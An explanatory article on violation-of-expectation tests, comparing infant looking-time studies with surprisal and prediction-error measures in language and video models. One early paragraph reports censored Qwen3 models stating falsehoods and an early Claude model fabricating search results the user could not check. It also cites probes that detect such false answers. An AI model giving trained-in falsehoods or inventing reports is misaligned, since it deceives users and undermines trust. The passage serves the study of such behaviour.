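# Violation-of-expectation tests of AI models: reading beliefs from surprise instead of answers

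## What a surprise test measures

A violation-of-expectation test presents two events that are alike except that one breaks a rule, and compares the responses to them. Developmental psychologists devised it for infants, who cannot yet answer questions but tend to look longer at an event that should be impossible. Researchers now run the same test on AI models that predict text or video, using a number computed from the model instead of looking time.

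Researchers measure a language model's surprise instead of just asking it questions because a wrong answer can have several causes, and the answer alone often doesn't show which one is responsible. The model may not know, or it may know but misread the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) borrows the psychologists' term "task demands" for whatever a test requires beyond the ability being tested. Children also fail tests because of these demands, sometimes simply because they haven't understood what the experimenter wants. A model that is asked "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" has to interpret the question, form a prediction for the text inside it, and then give that prediction as a reply. If a researcher instead looks up the probability the model gives to the word, the model only has to make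 the prediction. Task demands are different from difficulty in the ordinary sense. Using bigger numbers makes an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same sums in a story changes what the test requires besides arithmetic.

Training can also produce wrong answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The models frequently produce falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which is good evidence that they have the facts. A model may also mislead during ordinary work. The same paper cites an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results it knew the user could not check.

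In a violation-of-expectation test nobody asks the model anything. The tester shows it an outcome and measures how unexpected that outcome was.

### Where the number comes from

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which is a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A model trained only to predict the next word, on a very large body of text, is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer or continue the text in some other way, because it has learned only how texts continue. Developers usually train it further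 to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, partly with hundreds of thousands of example questions and answers. The result is called a post-trained model, as all the familiar chatbots are.

Surprisal turns the probability of a word into a measure of how unexpected the word was:

S = −log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gave a word before it appeared, and surprisal is measured in bits. A word that was certain to appear has p = 1 and a surprisal of 0. At p = 0.5 the surprisal is 1 bit, and each further halving of p adds 1 bit, so p = 0.001 gives about 10 bits. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.2 bits and "that" has 3.6. The probability of a phrase is the product of its words' probabilities, so taking the logarithm makes the phrase's surprisal the sum of its words' surprisals. Likewise, if a model splits a word into two tokens, the tester adds their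 surprisals.

In *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019) treat a word's surprisal as the counterpart of the time a person spends reading it. They also point out that surprisal is each word's contribution to the loss, which training reduces. Surprisal is therefore about as close as one can get to measuring what the model does without examining its internals.

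Video models need a different measure of surprise. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, has an encoder, which turns video into a representation (a large set of numbers that summarises what is in the frames), and a predictor, which is trained to predict the representation of masked parts of the video. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) had V-JEPA encode the frames so far and predict the representation of the frames to come. They then encoded the actual frames. The prediction error is the distance between the two representations. One common choice of distance is the average of |ẑ − z| over all the numbers, where ẑ is the predicted representation and z is the encoding of the actual frames.

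Some video models predict pixels rather than representations. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) scores both kinds of model in the same way, except that the target is pixels for one and representations for the other. Unlike surprisal, prediction error in representation space has no common scale, so a distance of 0.5 in one model's representations cannot be compared with 0.5 in another's. This is one more reason to compare two scenes within the same model.

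Both kinds of model are neural networks, which compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, as they process an input layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction, used to read some property from the activations. To train one, a researcher usually collects activations a for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fits weights w so that the weighted sum w·a is high for one label and low for the other. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on data unrelated to the censored topics and could still use them to identify the Qwen models' false answers.

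Probes need their own training data, though, and Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, notes from earlier work that they may not reflect how the model uses the information they find. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compares three ways of testing the same linguistic abilities. Scores were lowest for direct questions, higher for probabilities and highest for internal representations. That ordering fits the idea that questions understate ability, but some of the gain from probabilities to internal representations could also come from what the reading method learned from labelled examples.

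The surprise score is the number that a researcher takes as the model's surprise, whichever signal it comes from. Calling it "surprise", without implying that the model feels anything, still involves an assumption about what the number stands for. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call such assumptions "linking hypotheses" when they tie a model's outputs to measures of human behaviour. They warn that a model may match humans well under one linking hypothesis but less well, or not at all, under another.

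### The four steps

All these tests have the same four steps, and Katz's example about the capital of France is short enough to follow through each one.

The tester first builds a matched pair, which is two texts or scenes that differ only in the feature that breaks the expectation. Here the texts are "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Tokyo". Matching helps control for influences on probability that have nothing to do with capitals, such as sentence length and the general frequency of words (Pasternak, 2026, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*).

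Next the model has to form an expectation. It processes "The capital of France is", which is identical in both texts, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In a video test, the opening frames serve the same purpose.

The tester then measures the model's surprise at the point where the two texts differ. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Tokyo" a probability of 0.001. The surprisal is 1 bit for "Paris" and about 10 bits for "Tokyo".

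The surprisal of "Tokyo" is 9 bits higher than that of "Paris" (10 minus 1), so the model passes on this pair. The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 500 to 1. If the model had kept most of its probability for other continuations, such as "a" or "known", and had given "Paris" only 0.05 and "Tokyo" 0.0001, both surprisals would have been 3.3 bits higher and the difference would still be 9 bits. A single surprisal is hard to interpret because it also depends on how much probability the model gives to other continuations. For video, *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) similarly subtracts the prediction error for the possible scene from the prediction error for the impossible one, and counts a positive result as correct. A benchmark repeats this over many pairs and reports the share with a positive result, which would be half if the model were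 guessing.

Reading an expectation off the probabilities in this way is direct measurement, as opposed to collecting a prompted answer, which the model writes in reply to a question. Direct measurement is useful with base models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that cannot respond in the format a test requires, but may still show the ability being tested in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions. The same can hold for problems that are easier to check than to solve. According to *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026), a well-trained model can give a correct solution a higher likelihood than an incorrect one yet fail to produce a correct solution itself.

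Asking a model sometimes works better than measuring its surprise. Pasternak tested whether models know which word in a sentence should be stressed, using capitals or italics to mark the stress. In the larger Gemma 4 models, a forced choice between a good and a bad sentence gave much better results than comparing their probabilities. His explanation is that models seldom write emphasised words unprompted, so the unusual typography distorts the probabilities of both sentences.

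### Stated and held belief

A model's stated belief is the one it gives in its answers, while its held belief is the one reflected in its expectations and internal states, as far as anyone can measure them.

A language model's answer to a prompt is sampled from next-word probabilities, the same kind of probabilities used to compute surprisal. Only the preceding text differs, because it now includes a question and, for a post-trained model, usually the layout of a conversation. It is therefore not quite right to picture the held belief in a part of the model that the answers do not come from. A gap between stated and held belief is a mismatch between what the model does in one setting and what it does in others, or between its output and its activations.

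*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports such a mismatch. The study identifies a model's internal state in two ways, by the estimate the model reports and by how it continues and revises afterwards. In the smaller models, stating a rate changed the reported estimate but not the continuation, while showing a record of outcomes changed the continuation but not the estimate. The two measures came closer together in larger models. A shown record also affected the estimates of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, and a stated rate also affected how Qwen3.8-27B continued.

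*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports something similar on a larger scale. It treats a model's belief about each case as a hidden number between 0 and 1, inferred from the model's responses to many different prompts about that case. The cases included patients who might need a test for kidney disease and players in a game of Werewolf who might be the werewolf. For highly capable models, the inferred number predicted responses that the researchers had held back, ranking them correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, and the probabilities these models stated outright were fairly good measures of that number. Weaker models were much less predictable. Asking may therefore be a reasonable way to find out what a strong model believes when nothing pushes it towards a false answer, and surprise tests are of more interest in other cases.

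*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model therefore always holds a belief in some context, and a measurement from one context may not apply to another.

### From a positive score to a belief

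A positive surprise score does not settle whether the signal reflects the violation, whether that shows an expectation, or whether the expectation is a belief. People easily assume that each of these follows from the one before.

A score can have the right sign for reasons unconnected with the violation. Xu and Cai marked where and when the violation becomes visible in each pair of videos, then computed the score both over the whole scene and over the marked region alone. Across 150 pairs, an early training stage of their V-JEPA model got 47 right by both methods and 60 wrong by both. Another 24 were right only in the marked region and 19 only over the whole scene. In one of those 19, the score was just above zero (0.0007) for the whole scene but clearly negative (−0.03) for the marked region, where the model had predicted the possible event worse than the impossible one. An ordinary benchmark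 would have counted this pair as a success. This problem is easier to avoid in text, where testers can measure the surprisal of the exact word that breaks the expectation.

A surprise signal in the right place may still come from something other than the expectation being tested. In *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) argue that an infant's response to a violation does not establish the expectation until researchers have considered other explanations, such as perceptual biases or a preference for the familiar. In the France example, "Tokyo" might be more surprising only because it is rarer than "Paris" in the training text. Reversing the pair tests this. After "The capital of Japan is", a model that has learned the capitals should give "Paris" the higher surprisal, whereas a model that merely favours the more common word will still give "Tokyo"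 the higher surprisal. This test does not rule out simple word association, because "Japan" and "Tokyo" often appear together in text. Ruling that out takes further pairs.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) reports that the video model V-JEPA 2.1 scored 0.736 on a test of predicting the future, while a control with the same encoder but no predictor scored 0.444. Much of the model's apparent foresight on that test comes from the similarity between one moment of a video and the next.

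Whether an expectation amounts to a belief is a harder question, and partly a philosophical one. Futrell and colleagues use the word "belief" freely. They say that a person or model "had some belief" about the structure of a sentence when a later word overturns the analysis that the sentence first suggested. But this is a belief about how a sentence will continue. Katz is more cautious, writing that the model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, or at least that the word "Paris" tends to end such statements in the training data. Either would lead the model to expect "Paris". The two would lead to different expectations wherever people often write something false, because a good predictor of text should expect the falsehood there, whatever else it has learned about the subject.

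## How infants are tested, and what their looking shows

The method came out of a dispute about object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed that if someone covers an attractive toy with a cloth, babies younger than about nine months do not try to lift the cloth, even though they can lift cloths and grasp toys. He concluded that for a young infant the hidden toy no longer exists.

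Other psychologists suspected that the task required too much besides object permanence. The infant has to move the cloth in order to get the toy, and Piaget's own observations showed that infants start combining actions in this way at about nine months, the same age they start to search. A baby who leaves the cloth alone might therefore lack object permanence or only the skill of combining actions. Hu and Frank make the same point about task demands in language models.

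In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist T. G. R. Bower tried tests that did not require infants to search, for example by recording whether they looked ahead to where an object would reappear after passing behind a screen. Margoni and colleagues report that other researchers found confounds in these experiments or failed to replicate them. Some of the results also fitted Piaget's theory, since an infant who looks further along an object's path may only be continuing an eye movement that had already begun.

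### The rotating screen

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, adapted an established technique called habituation. Infants who see the same thing repeatedly look at it less and less, then look longer at something new if they can tell the difference. The researchers wanted to find out whether infants would also look longer at something impossible.

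Twenty-one infants took part, with an average age of five months and 12 days. Each sat on a parent's lap, facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage, with nothing behind it. The screen rose like a drawbridge, kept turning until it lay flat on the far side, 180 degrees from where it started, and then came back. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds or had looked for two minutes. The trials continued until the infant was looking no more than half as long as at the start, which took about seven trials on average.

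The experimenters then placed a bright yellow box behind the screen, where the infant could see it until the rising screen hid it. In the possible event, the screen stopped at 120 degrees, when it reached the box, and rotated back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, then rotated back to reveal the box intact. To create this effect, the experimenters used a one-way mirror and a change of lighting to replace the stage, mid-movement, with an identical one that had no box. Each infant saw the two events alternately, up to three times each, while observers who could not see the stage timed how long the infant looked.

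The infants looked longer at the impossible event (p = 0.0004), whichever event they saw first. The impossible event showed a 180-degree rotation, which they had already watched many times, while the possible event showed a 120-degree rotation, which was new to them. Infants who didn't take the hidden box into account should therefore have looked longer at the possible event.

Infants might simply like bigger movements, however. To check this, Baillargeon and colleagues tested another 22 infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, so both rotations were possible. These infants showed no overall preference. The control was imperfect, because those who saw the 180-degree rotation first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

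Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger infants and slightly different equipment. The control group now saw no box at all. The average looking times per trial were:

| Infants | Full rotation (180°) | Shorter rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box | 29.2 s | 17.7 s |
| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 s | 16.2 s |
| 3½ months, box, fast habituators | 23.8 s | 14.7 s |
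| 3½ months, box, slow habituators | 23.5 s | 27.7 s |
| 3½ months, toy, fast habituators | 22.0 s | 14.2 s |
| 3½ months, toy, slow habituators | 23.2 s | 26.4 s |

The older group's result is clear, but the infants of about three and a half months showed no significant preference as a group. After examining the data, Baillargeon divided them into fast habituators, who had lost interest in the screen within six or seven trials, and slow ones. Only the fast habituators showed the preference. A division chosen after seeing the data can make chance variation look like a finding, so she tested 24 more infants with a Mr Potato Head toy in place of the box and applied the same division. Again, only the fast habituators showed the preference. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence for object permanence at this age comes from just 21 fast habituators across the two experiments.

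### What happens before the test

In the rotating-screen experiment, habituation familiarized infants with an odd movement. Margoni and colleagues call trials with this purpose introduction trials. They help infants follow the test events, but may be unnecessary when those events are simple. In a 1993 experiment described in the review, Needham and Baillargeon showed infants of four and a half months a gloved hand releasing a box either on a platform or in midair beside it. The box stayed where it was both times. With no earlier trials, the infants looked longer at the box in midair, which should have fallen. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box in the same two positions.

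Modulation trials give infants information that makes one of the test events impossible. In an experiment by Kotovsky and Baillargeon, 11-month-olds watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. They then looked longer when a small cylinder sent the bug to the end of the track than when a large one did. Other infants had seen the medium cylinder send the bug to the end. They had no reason to expect the small cylinder to send it less far, and they looked equally long at the two events.

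Hint trials suggest how an apparently impossible event could have happened. Baillargeon and Graber showed infants of five and a half months a toy rabbit, tall on some trials and short on others, that went behind a wide screen and came out at the other side. The experimenters then cut a window in the upper half of the screen. The short rabbit could pass below the window unseen, but the tall one should have appeared in it and did not. The infants looked longer at the tall rabbit's trip. Other infants had first seen two rabbits standing still, one on each side of the screen, both tall on some trials and both short on others. These infants looked equally long at the tall and short rabbits' trips. With two tall rabbits, one could stop behind the screen before reaching the window while the other came out on the far side.

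The infants' loss of surprise after the hint is better evidence of what they expected than the surprise itself. A sceptic can attribute their longer looking at the tall rabbit's trip to anything that distinguishes it from the short rabbit's, such as the rabbit's height or its position relative to the window. Those differences were all still there after the hint, but the infants now had a way to make sense of the event. It is hard to see why that should matter unless they had expected the rabbit to appear.

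Bogartz, Shinskey and Speaker proposed a rival explanation of the rabbit experiment in 1997, in which infants watch the rabbit's face and take in only the strip of screen at that height. Only the tall rabbit's strip includes part of the new window, so its trip looks more novel. But the strip still includes the window after a hint, so on this account the infants should still have looked longer. Margoni and colleagues also doubt that infants could overlook a window about seven times the size of the rabbit's face.

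Infants sometimes seem to find an explanation without a hint. At three and a half months, they showed little surprise when a toy mouse passed behind a screen without appearing in the screen's low window, perhaps because they assumed that there were two mice. When the experimenters lowered the screen at the start of each trial to reveal only one mouse, the infants were surprised. Equal looking can therefore mean either that infants noticed nothing wrong or that they found an explanation. It can also result from testing too few infants, so a control is convincing only if its result differs significantly from the main experiment's.

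### The case for novelty and familiarity

Margoni and colleagues call an interpretation conceptual if it credits infants with expectations about the world, and non-conceptual if it explains their looking by something simpler, such as a liking for movement or novelty. A liking for novelty seems unlikely to explain the rotating-screen result, since the impossible event used the familiar rotation. However, infants sometimes prefer what is familiar, apparently because they like to finish taking something in before they move on. In a 1982 experiment by Rose and colleagues, infants of three and a half months preferred a familiar object after looking at it for 10 seconds, but preferred a new one after looking at the familiar one for 30 seconds. Infants of six and a half months switched sooner, preferring the familiar object after 5 seconds and the new one after 15.

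Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, showed with a simple model why this matters. They treated an infant's looking time as a general level L plus or minus three effects. CS is the effect of a change in the screen's rotation since habituation, CB is the effect of a change in whether the box is present, and P is the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added if the change or the impossibility is there and subtracted if it is not. For infants habituated to the full rotation without a box, the model gives:

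Impossible event = L − CS + CB + P

Possible event = L + CS + CB − P

The difference between them is 2P − 2CS. It is positive if infants look longer at impossible events (P above zero) or if they prefer the rotation they already know (CS below zero). The 1985 experiment could not distinguish these two explanations.

To separate them, the critics habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the full rotation alone, the full rotation through the box, or the short rotation up to the box. They then tested every infant on those three events and on a short rotation without a box. Looking times depended on what had changed since habituation, and adding P to the model explained practically nothing more (p = 0.92). The infants habituated as in 1985 looked at the impossible event for 13.9 seconds and at the possible one for 18.7 seconds, the reverse of the original result, though the difference was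 not significant. Infants habituated to the impossible event lost interest about as quickly as the other groups, which is odd if they found it surprising.

In a second experiment, Bogartz and colleagues varied the number of familiarization trials for 52 infants. After only three trials with the full rotation, infants looked longer at the impossible event than at the possible one. After seven trials, they showed no significant preference, though they leaned slightly toward the possible event. Familiarity can therefore produce the 1985 pattern, but it is less certain that it did so in 1985, because those infants had about seven habituation trials on average, closer to the group that showed no preference. The critics answer that infants take in different amounts even when they meet the same habituation criterion, and that most of those tested in 1985 happened to prefer the familiar rotation.

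The critics also disagree with each other. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer skipped habituation and found that infants looked longer at the larger rotation even with no box present, which they attributed to a preference for motion. Bogartz and colleagues found no such preference in their own data, but they acknowledge that it may appear when infants have no earlier event to compare with.

### The reply, and a broader objection

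Margoni and colleagues answer the familiarity account partly with the older controls. If infants looked longer at the full rotation because they were still taking it in, they should also have done so when the box was absent or out of the way, but they did not. The slow habituators of 1987 had presumably taken in the least, so they should have preferred the familiar rotation most strongly, but they looked about equally at the two events. In experiments without earlier trials, like the one with the falling box, the session has not made either event more familiar than the other.

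Their review also describes infants who look longer at events that are possible. At seven and a half months, infants seem to expect a box to fall unless at least half of its underside is supported. This rule is wrong for a box balanced on its middle. Researchers therefore predicted that infants of that age would look longer when a box stayed up with only the middle third of its underside supported, and the infants did. A general unease at strange sights would not explain this result, because nothing strange happens.

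None of this explains why infants showed no preference for the impossible event when Bogartz and colleagues habituated them the same way as in 1985. The task may have been too confusing. Margoni and colleagues warn that more than two different test events can be too much for infants, and these infants saw four. But their review also lists many other reasons why a test might fail, including fatigue, poor pacing and too many or too few early trials. A defender of the method can use such reasons to explain away almost any negative result unless someone tests the proposed reason, for instance by repeating the experiment with two events.

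Paulus (2022) argues in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?* that psychologists should give the method up. He compares it with other looking-time methods by counting the assumptions each one needs. If an infant looks longer at one of two pictures shown together, a researcher can infer that the infant tells them apart and prefers one. Habituation adds assumptions about memory and learning. A violation-of-expectation test also assumes that the researcher knows which features the infant notices and which of them seem familiar, and that the infant looks longer because a rule was broken. Paulus accepts that controls can exclude some alternative explanations, but argues that the scenes contain too many features to control them all.

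His argument is strongest for long social scenes, where an infant must work out what a person has seen and wants. It is weaker for the falling box test, which has few steps to follow and a control that keeps the box in the same places. Margoni and colleagues concede that one can always invent another low-level explanation, but reply that only a few will be plausible given what we know about how infants take in a scene.

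### Do the findings replicate?

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 published and unpublished studies of how infants reason about objects and people, covering 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at the first unexpected event than at the first expected one. This effect of 0.29 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.37) is small but well above zero. The same infants looked 1.7 seconds longer at the first expected event than at the last habituation or familiarization event, a difference that measures the effect of ordinary visual novelty.

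If the response to unexpected events were only a form of the response to visual novelty, the same factors should predict both, and they did not. The response to unexpected events was smaller in studies of older infants, while age made no difference to the response to visual novelty. Habituation went with a larger response to novelty but did not predict the response to unexpected events. This counts against the familiarity account as a general explanation, because the amount of habituation should matter a great deal if that account is right. It also doesn't support Baillargeon's division of infants into fast and slow habituators, although that division is based on how quickly infants habituate rather than how strongly.

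The average may be somewhat inflated. One test for publication bias found signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing, while another found none. The meta-analysis also does not include the rotating-screen experiments of 1985 and 1987, so it supports the method more than it supports the method's most famous result.

A newer preregistered study, *Amazed or Amused* (2026), tested 88 six-month-olds at home with two physically impossible events modelled on the classic ones. The infants looked at the impossible events more often than at the ordinary ones and were more likely to reach towards them, but they did not look at them for longer. How long they looked depended on whether they could see the person presenting the event. Looking duration alone would have suggested that the infants did not notice the violations.

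### Pupils, gaze and faces

Total looking time is one number per trial, so it cannot show when an infant noticed something. Pupil size can, because pupils widen slightly at unexpected events and eye trackers measure them many times a second. In one experiment that Margoni and colleagues describe, six-month-olds' pupils widened more when someone spooned food onto another person's hand even though nothing blocked the way to her mouth. But pupils respond even more to changes in light, so researchers have to match the brightness of the expected and unexpected events.

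Where an infant looks can reveal the reasoning that leads up to the surprise. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops, such as a snake and a ball. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one of the objects, leaving only the object's top visible. When the snake came out from behind the screen, the ball had to be in the cup. Some infants looked from the snake to the cup at that moment. The more often infants did this, the more surprised they were later if the ball came out from behind the screen instead of the snake. Looking ahead is less reliable evidence, since an infant may expect an outcome without looking towards it beforehand.

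Facial expressions have been less useful. Infants rarely look surprised the way adults do, and are more likely to go still or turn serious. In *Amazed or Amused*, smiles were rare. When infants could see the person presenting the events, they smiled most at the impossible events in early trials but at the ordinary ones later.

How infants handle the object afterwards is more informative than how long they look at it. Stahl and Feigenson let 11-month-olds handle a toy that had seemed either to pass through a solid obstacle or to hang in midair. Infants who had seen it pass through the obstacle were more likely to bang it, and those who had seen it hang in midair were more likely to drop it. Longer looking shows only that something held the infants' attention, but these actions matched the specific violation they had seen. In a later experiment by Perez and Feigenson, the extra exploration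 disappeared when infants saw that the obstacle had a hole in it.

### Controls to copy when testing a machine

Researchers who test video models on matched videos face most of the same rival explanations as those who test infants. Experimenters can partly control what an infant finds familiar through a few minutes of trials, but a model's familiarity comes from training data that the tester may be unable to search. A high surprise score may therefore only mean that such scenes were rare in that data.

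The simplest safeguard is to keep the unusual feature and remove the violation, as Baillargeon and colleagues did by moving the box aside. If a model's prediction error is just as high when the screen rotates fully with nothing in its way, the error has little to do with solid objects. The design Bogartz and colleagues used goes further by varying the screen's movement and the presence of the box separately. This design is easier to use with a model than with an infant, because a model does not tire and can start afresh for every scene.

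Hints and modulation trials also have direct equivalents in tests of models. A tester can show a model the second rabbit, or put an explanatory sentence before a text, and then measure the model's surprise at the same outcome as before. If the model's expectation concerns hidden objects, its surprise should fall. An unrelated addition of similar length should not have the same effect, and including one checks whether any extra material would lower the surprise. Testers can also look for faulty rules by including events that are possible but would surprise a model with a suspected misconception.

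Margoni and colleagues caution that looking times support only yes-or-no conclusions, so a difference twice as large does not mean that infants found the event twice as surprising. The same caution applies to prediction errors in a video model's representation space, because these errors have no common scale.

Testers should also choose their analysis in advance. In 1987, Baillargeon divided infants into fast and slow habituators only after looking at the data, so she needed a second group of infants to check the division. Someone testing a video model can choose among many layers, distance measures and time windows, and one of these choices may well give the expected result by chance. Testers can likewise check the result by scoring new scenes with the same choices.

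## From prediction error to a surprise score in video models

A video model gives a prediction error for each stretch of video it processes, and a tester has to turn these errors into one number. The tester's choices in doing this can change the result. V-JEPA, the most thoroughly tested of these models, is an example.

### Computing the score

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA on clips with large blocks of the picture hidden from start to finish. Garrido and colleagues tested it for surprise by hiding the future instead, a task it had not been trained on. Training on that task might not have helped, since a version trained with the last quarter of every clip also hidden seemed to do slightly worse on physics tests.

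The test splits a video into short overlapping windows. On IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated possible and impossible videos, each window has 16 frames and covers about two seconds. For each window, V-JEPA encodes the first C frames, called the context, and predicts the representation of the remaining M frames. A second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights during training, produces the target. It encodes the whole window, and the tester keeps only its representation of the last M frames. The window then moves forward two frames and the process repeats.

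The surprise for the window that starts at frame t is

S(t) = ‖p(f(x)) − g(y)‖₁

where x is the context, y is the frames that follow it, f and g are the two encoders and p is the predictor. The bars stand for the absolute-difference distance described earlier, known as the L1 distance. Averaging S(t) over all the windows gives a score for each video, and the paired score is again the impossible video's score minus the possible one's.

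The differences in surprise are small. In the IntPhys videos about object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and the paired score averaged 0.008. Surprise varied more than that among the possible videos (standard deviation 0.016), because some scenes are harder to predict. Pairing removes most of this variation, but a small difference can also come from noise. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* plots the surprise of several V-JEPA models over time for two pairs of videos, one that all the models classified correctly and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were very similar, and the study warns that accuracy based on average surprise is highly sensitive to noise.

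### Pixels or representations

Garrido and colleagues used VideoMAEv2 as an example of a model that predicts pixels. It learns much as V-JEPA does but fills in the hidden pixels themselves. It scored close to chance when the target was the actual pixels.

Pixel error is a poor measure of physical expectations because most pixels have little to do with the event. A small ball that vanishes changes only a few pixels, while a slightly misplaced texture can change thousands. In *IntPhys 2019*, which introduced the benchmark, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) note that a model with good physics might predict an object's position but get its colour or texture wrong. Their own pixel predictions failed to produce convincing motion, especially for small objects on a rich background, so they switched to predicting simplified pictures that label each area as object, screen or background.

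V-JEPA trains its encoder and predictor together, which pushes the encoder to leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of leaves moving in the wind.

The poor scores of models trained on pixels may partly reflect how researchers measure the error, and not only a lack of physical expectations. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) measured the surprise of Cosmos, an Nvidia video model that predicts compressed codes for the coming frames. A decoder can turn these codes into pixels. On the original IntPhys, comparing pixels gave chance accuracy, while comparing codes from the same model gave about 85 percent. The codes come from a system built to reconstruct images, so a representation need not be learned in V-JEPA's way to be useful for this test.

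### Averages, windows and frame rates

Averaging surprise over time works well for comparing paired videos, because everything the two videos share cancels out. It works less well for judging a single video, because the average then also reflects how complicated the scene is. The alternative is to use the maximum, which is the surprise at the most surprising moment. On object permanence in the IntPhys test set, the larger V-JEPA model misjudged 0.3 percent of pairs with the average and 4.4 percent with the maximum. For single videos, the error rates were 38 percent with the average and 19 percent with the maximum. But the maximum did worse than the average on single videos in which an object's path broke off behind a screen.

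The frame rate determines how much time a window covers. Sixteen frames last 2.1 seconds at 7.5 frames per second and 3.2 seconds at 5 frames per second. A lower rate covers more time but makes the motion coarser, which Garrido and colleagues suspect is one reason V-JEPA does badly on collisions. If an object stays hidden for longer than the window, the model has no record of it. Even a long window may not be enough. Bordes and colleagues gave V-JEPA a context that reached back almost 200 frames, which included the ball before it was hidden. Surprise rose when the ball first rolled into view and sped up, but it was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones when the ball was due to reappear.

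Within a window, the context length determines how many frames the model can use and how many it must predict. With 2 frames of context, V-JEPA has to predict the next 14, while with 10 it has to predict only 6. Garrido and colleagues tried several context lengths and, for each property and each model, reported the accuracy at the length that scored best. On IntPhys, they avoided choosing a length by taking the lowest surprise across all context lengths for each starting frame. This also filters out some spikes from ordinary events, such as an object entering the scene.

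Because the best result is chosen, the reported accuracies estimate the most a model can do. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the choice for two reasons. They wanted to know whether a model has the information needed for the task at all, and the scenes for any one property are so alike that tuning on some of them would leak information about the rest. But the best of several noisy results tends to be too high, even for a model that is only guessing. If such a model were tested on 60 pairs at five context lengths and the five results were independent, the best would average between 57 and 58 percent instead of 50. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all five results come from the same videos. Bordes and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own procedure.

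Garrido and colleagues also tried one fixed context length for every property and benchmark. This is a fairer comparison with infants, who are not told which property an experiment tests. V-JEPA's accuracy fell only slightly, so the choice of context length can't account for its high scores. But that choice makes accuracies in the mid-fifties hard to distinguish from guessing.

### Four videos instead of two

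Suppose a test of object permanence has one video in which a single object goes behind a screen and is still alone when the screen comes down, and another in which there are now two objects. A model might find the second video more surprising just because two objects are harder to predict than one. IntPhys deals with this by making the videos in sets of four. Riochet and colleagues combined two beginnings (one object or two) with two endings (one object or two):

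| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with one object | Possible | Impossible |
| Begins with two objects | Impossible | Possible |

The four videos combine two beginnings with two endings, and each ending is possible after only one of the beginnings. The two possible videos together contain the same frames, pixel for pixel, as the two impossible ones, so the two pairs differ only in the order of events.

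A little algebra shows what this rules out. Suppose a model's surprise depends on the beginning and the ending separately, as b₁ or b₂ for a beginning with one or two objects, plus e₁ or e₂ for the ending. Then:

Possible videos: (b₁ + e₁) + (b₂ + e₂)

Impossible videos: (b₁ + e₂) + (b₂ + e₁)

The totals are equal, so a model that gives crowded scenes higher surprise scores has no advantage. If the tester scores pairs instead of whole sets, the same bias produces one right answer and one wrong answer, for an accuracy of 50 percent. Bogartz and colleagues designed their rotating-screen experiment on much the same principle.

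Bordes and colleagues kept the design in IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with more realistic scenes. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks. The ball should roll straight on when the path is clear and change course when it meets the bricks, so rolling straight on is possible in one setting and impossible in the other.

The design does not exclude every shortcut. A model that predicts that whatever was last visible will stay the same would pass the set with one or two objects if it retained the beginning of the video while the screen was up. Some IntPhys videos therefore contain two opposite violations, such as an object that appears from nowhere and later vanishes. The first and last frames then match, so a model has to detect what happens between them.

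### Untrained networks as a baseline

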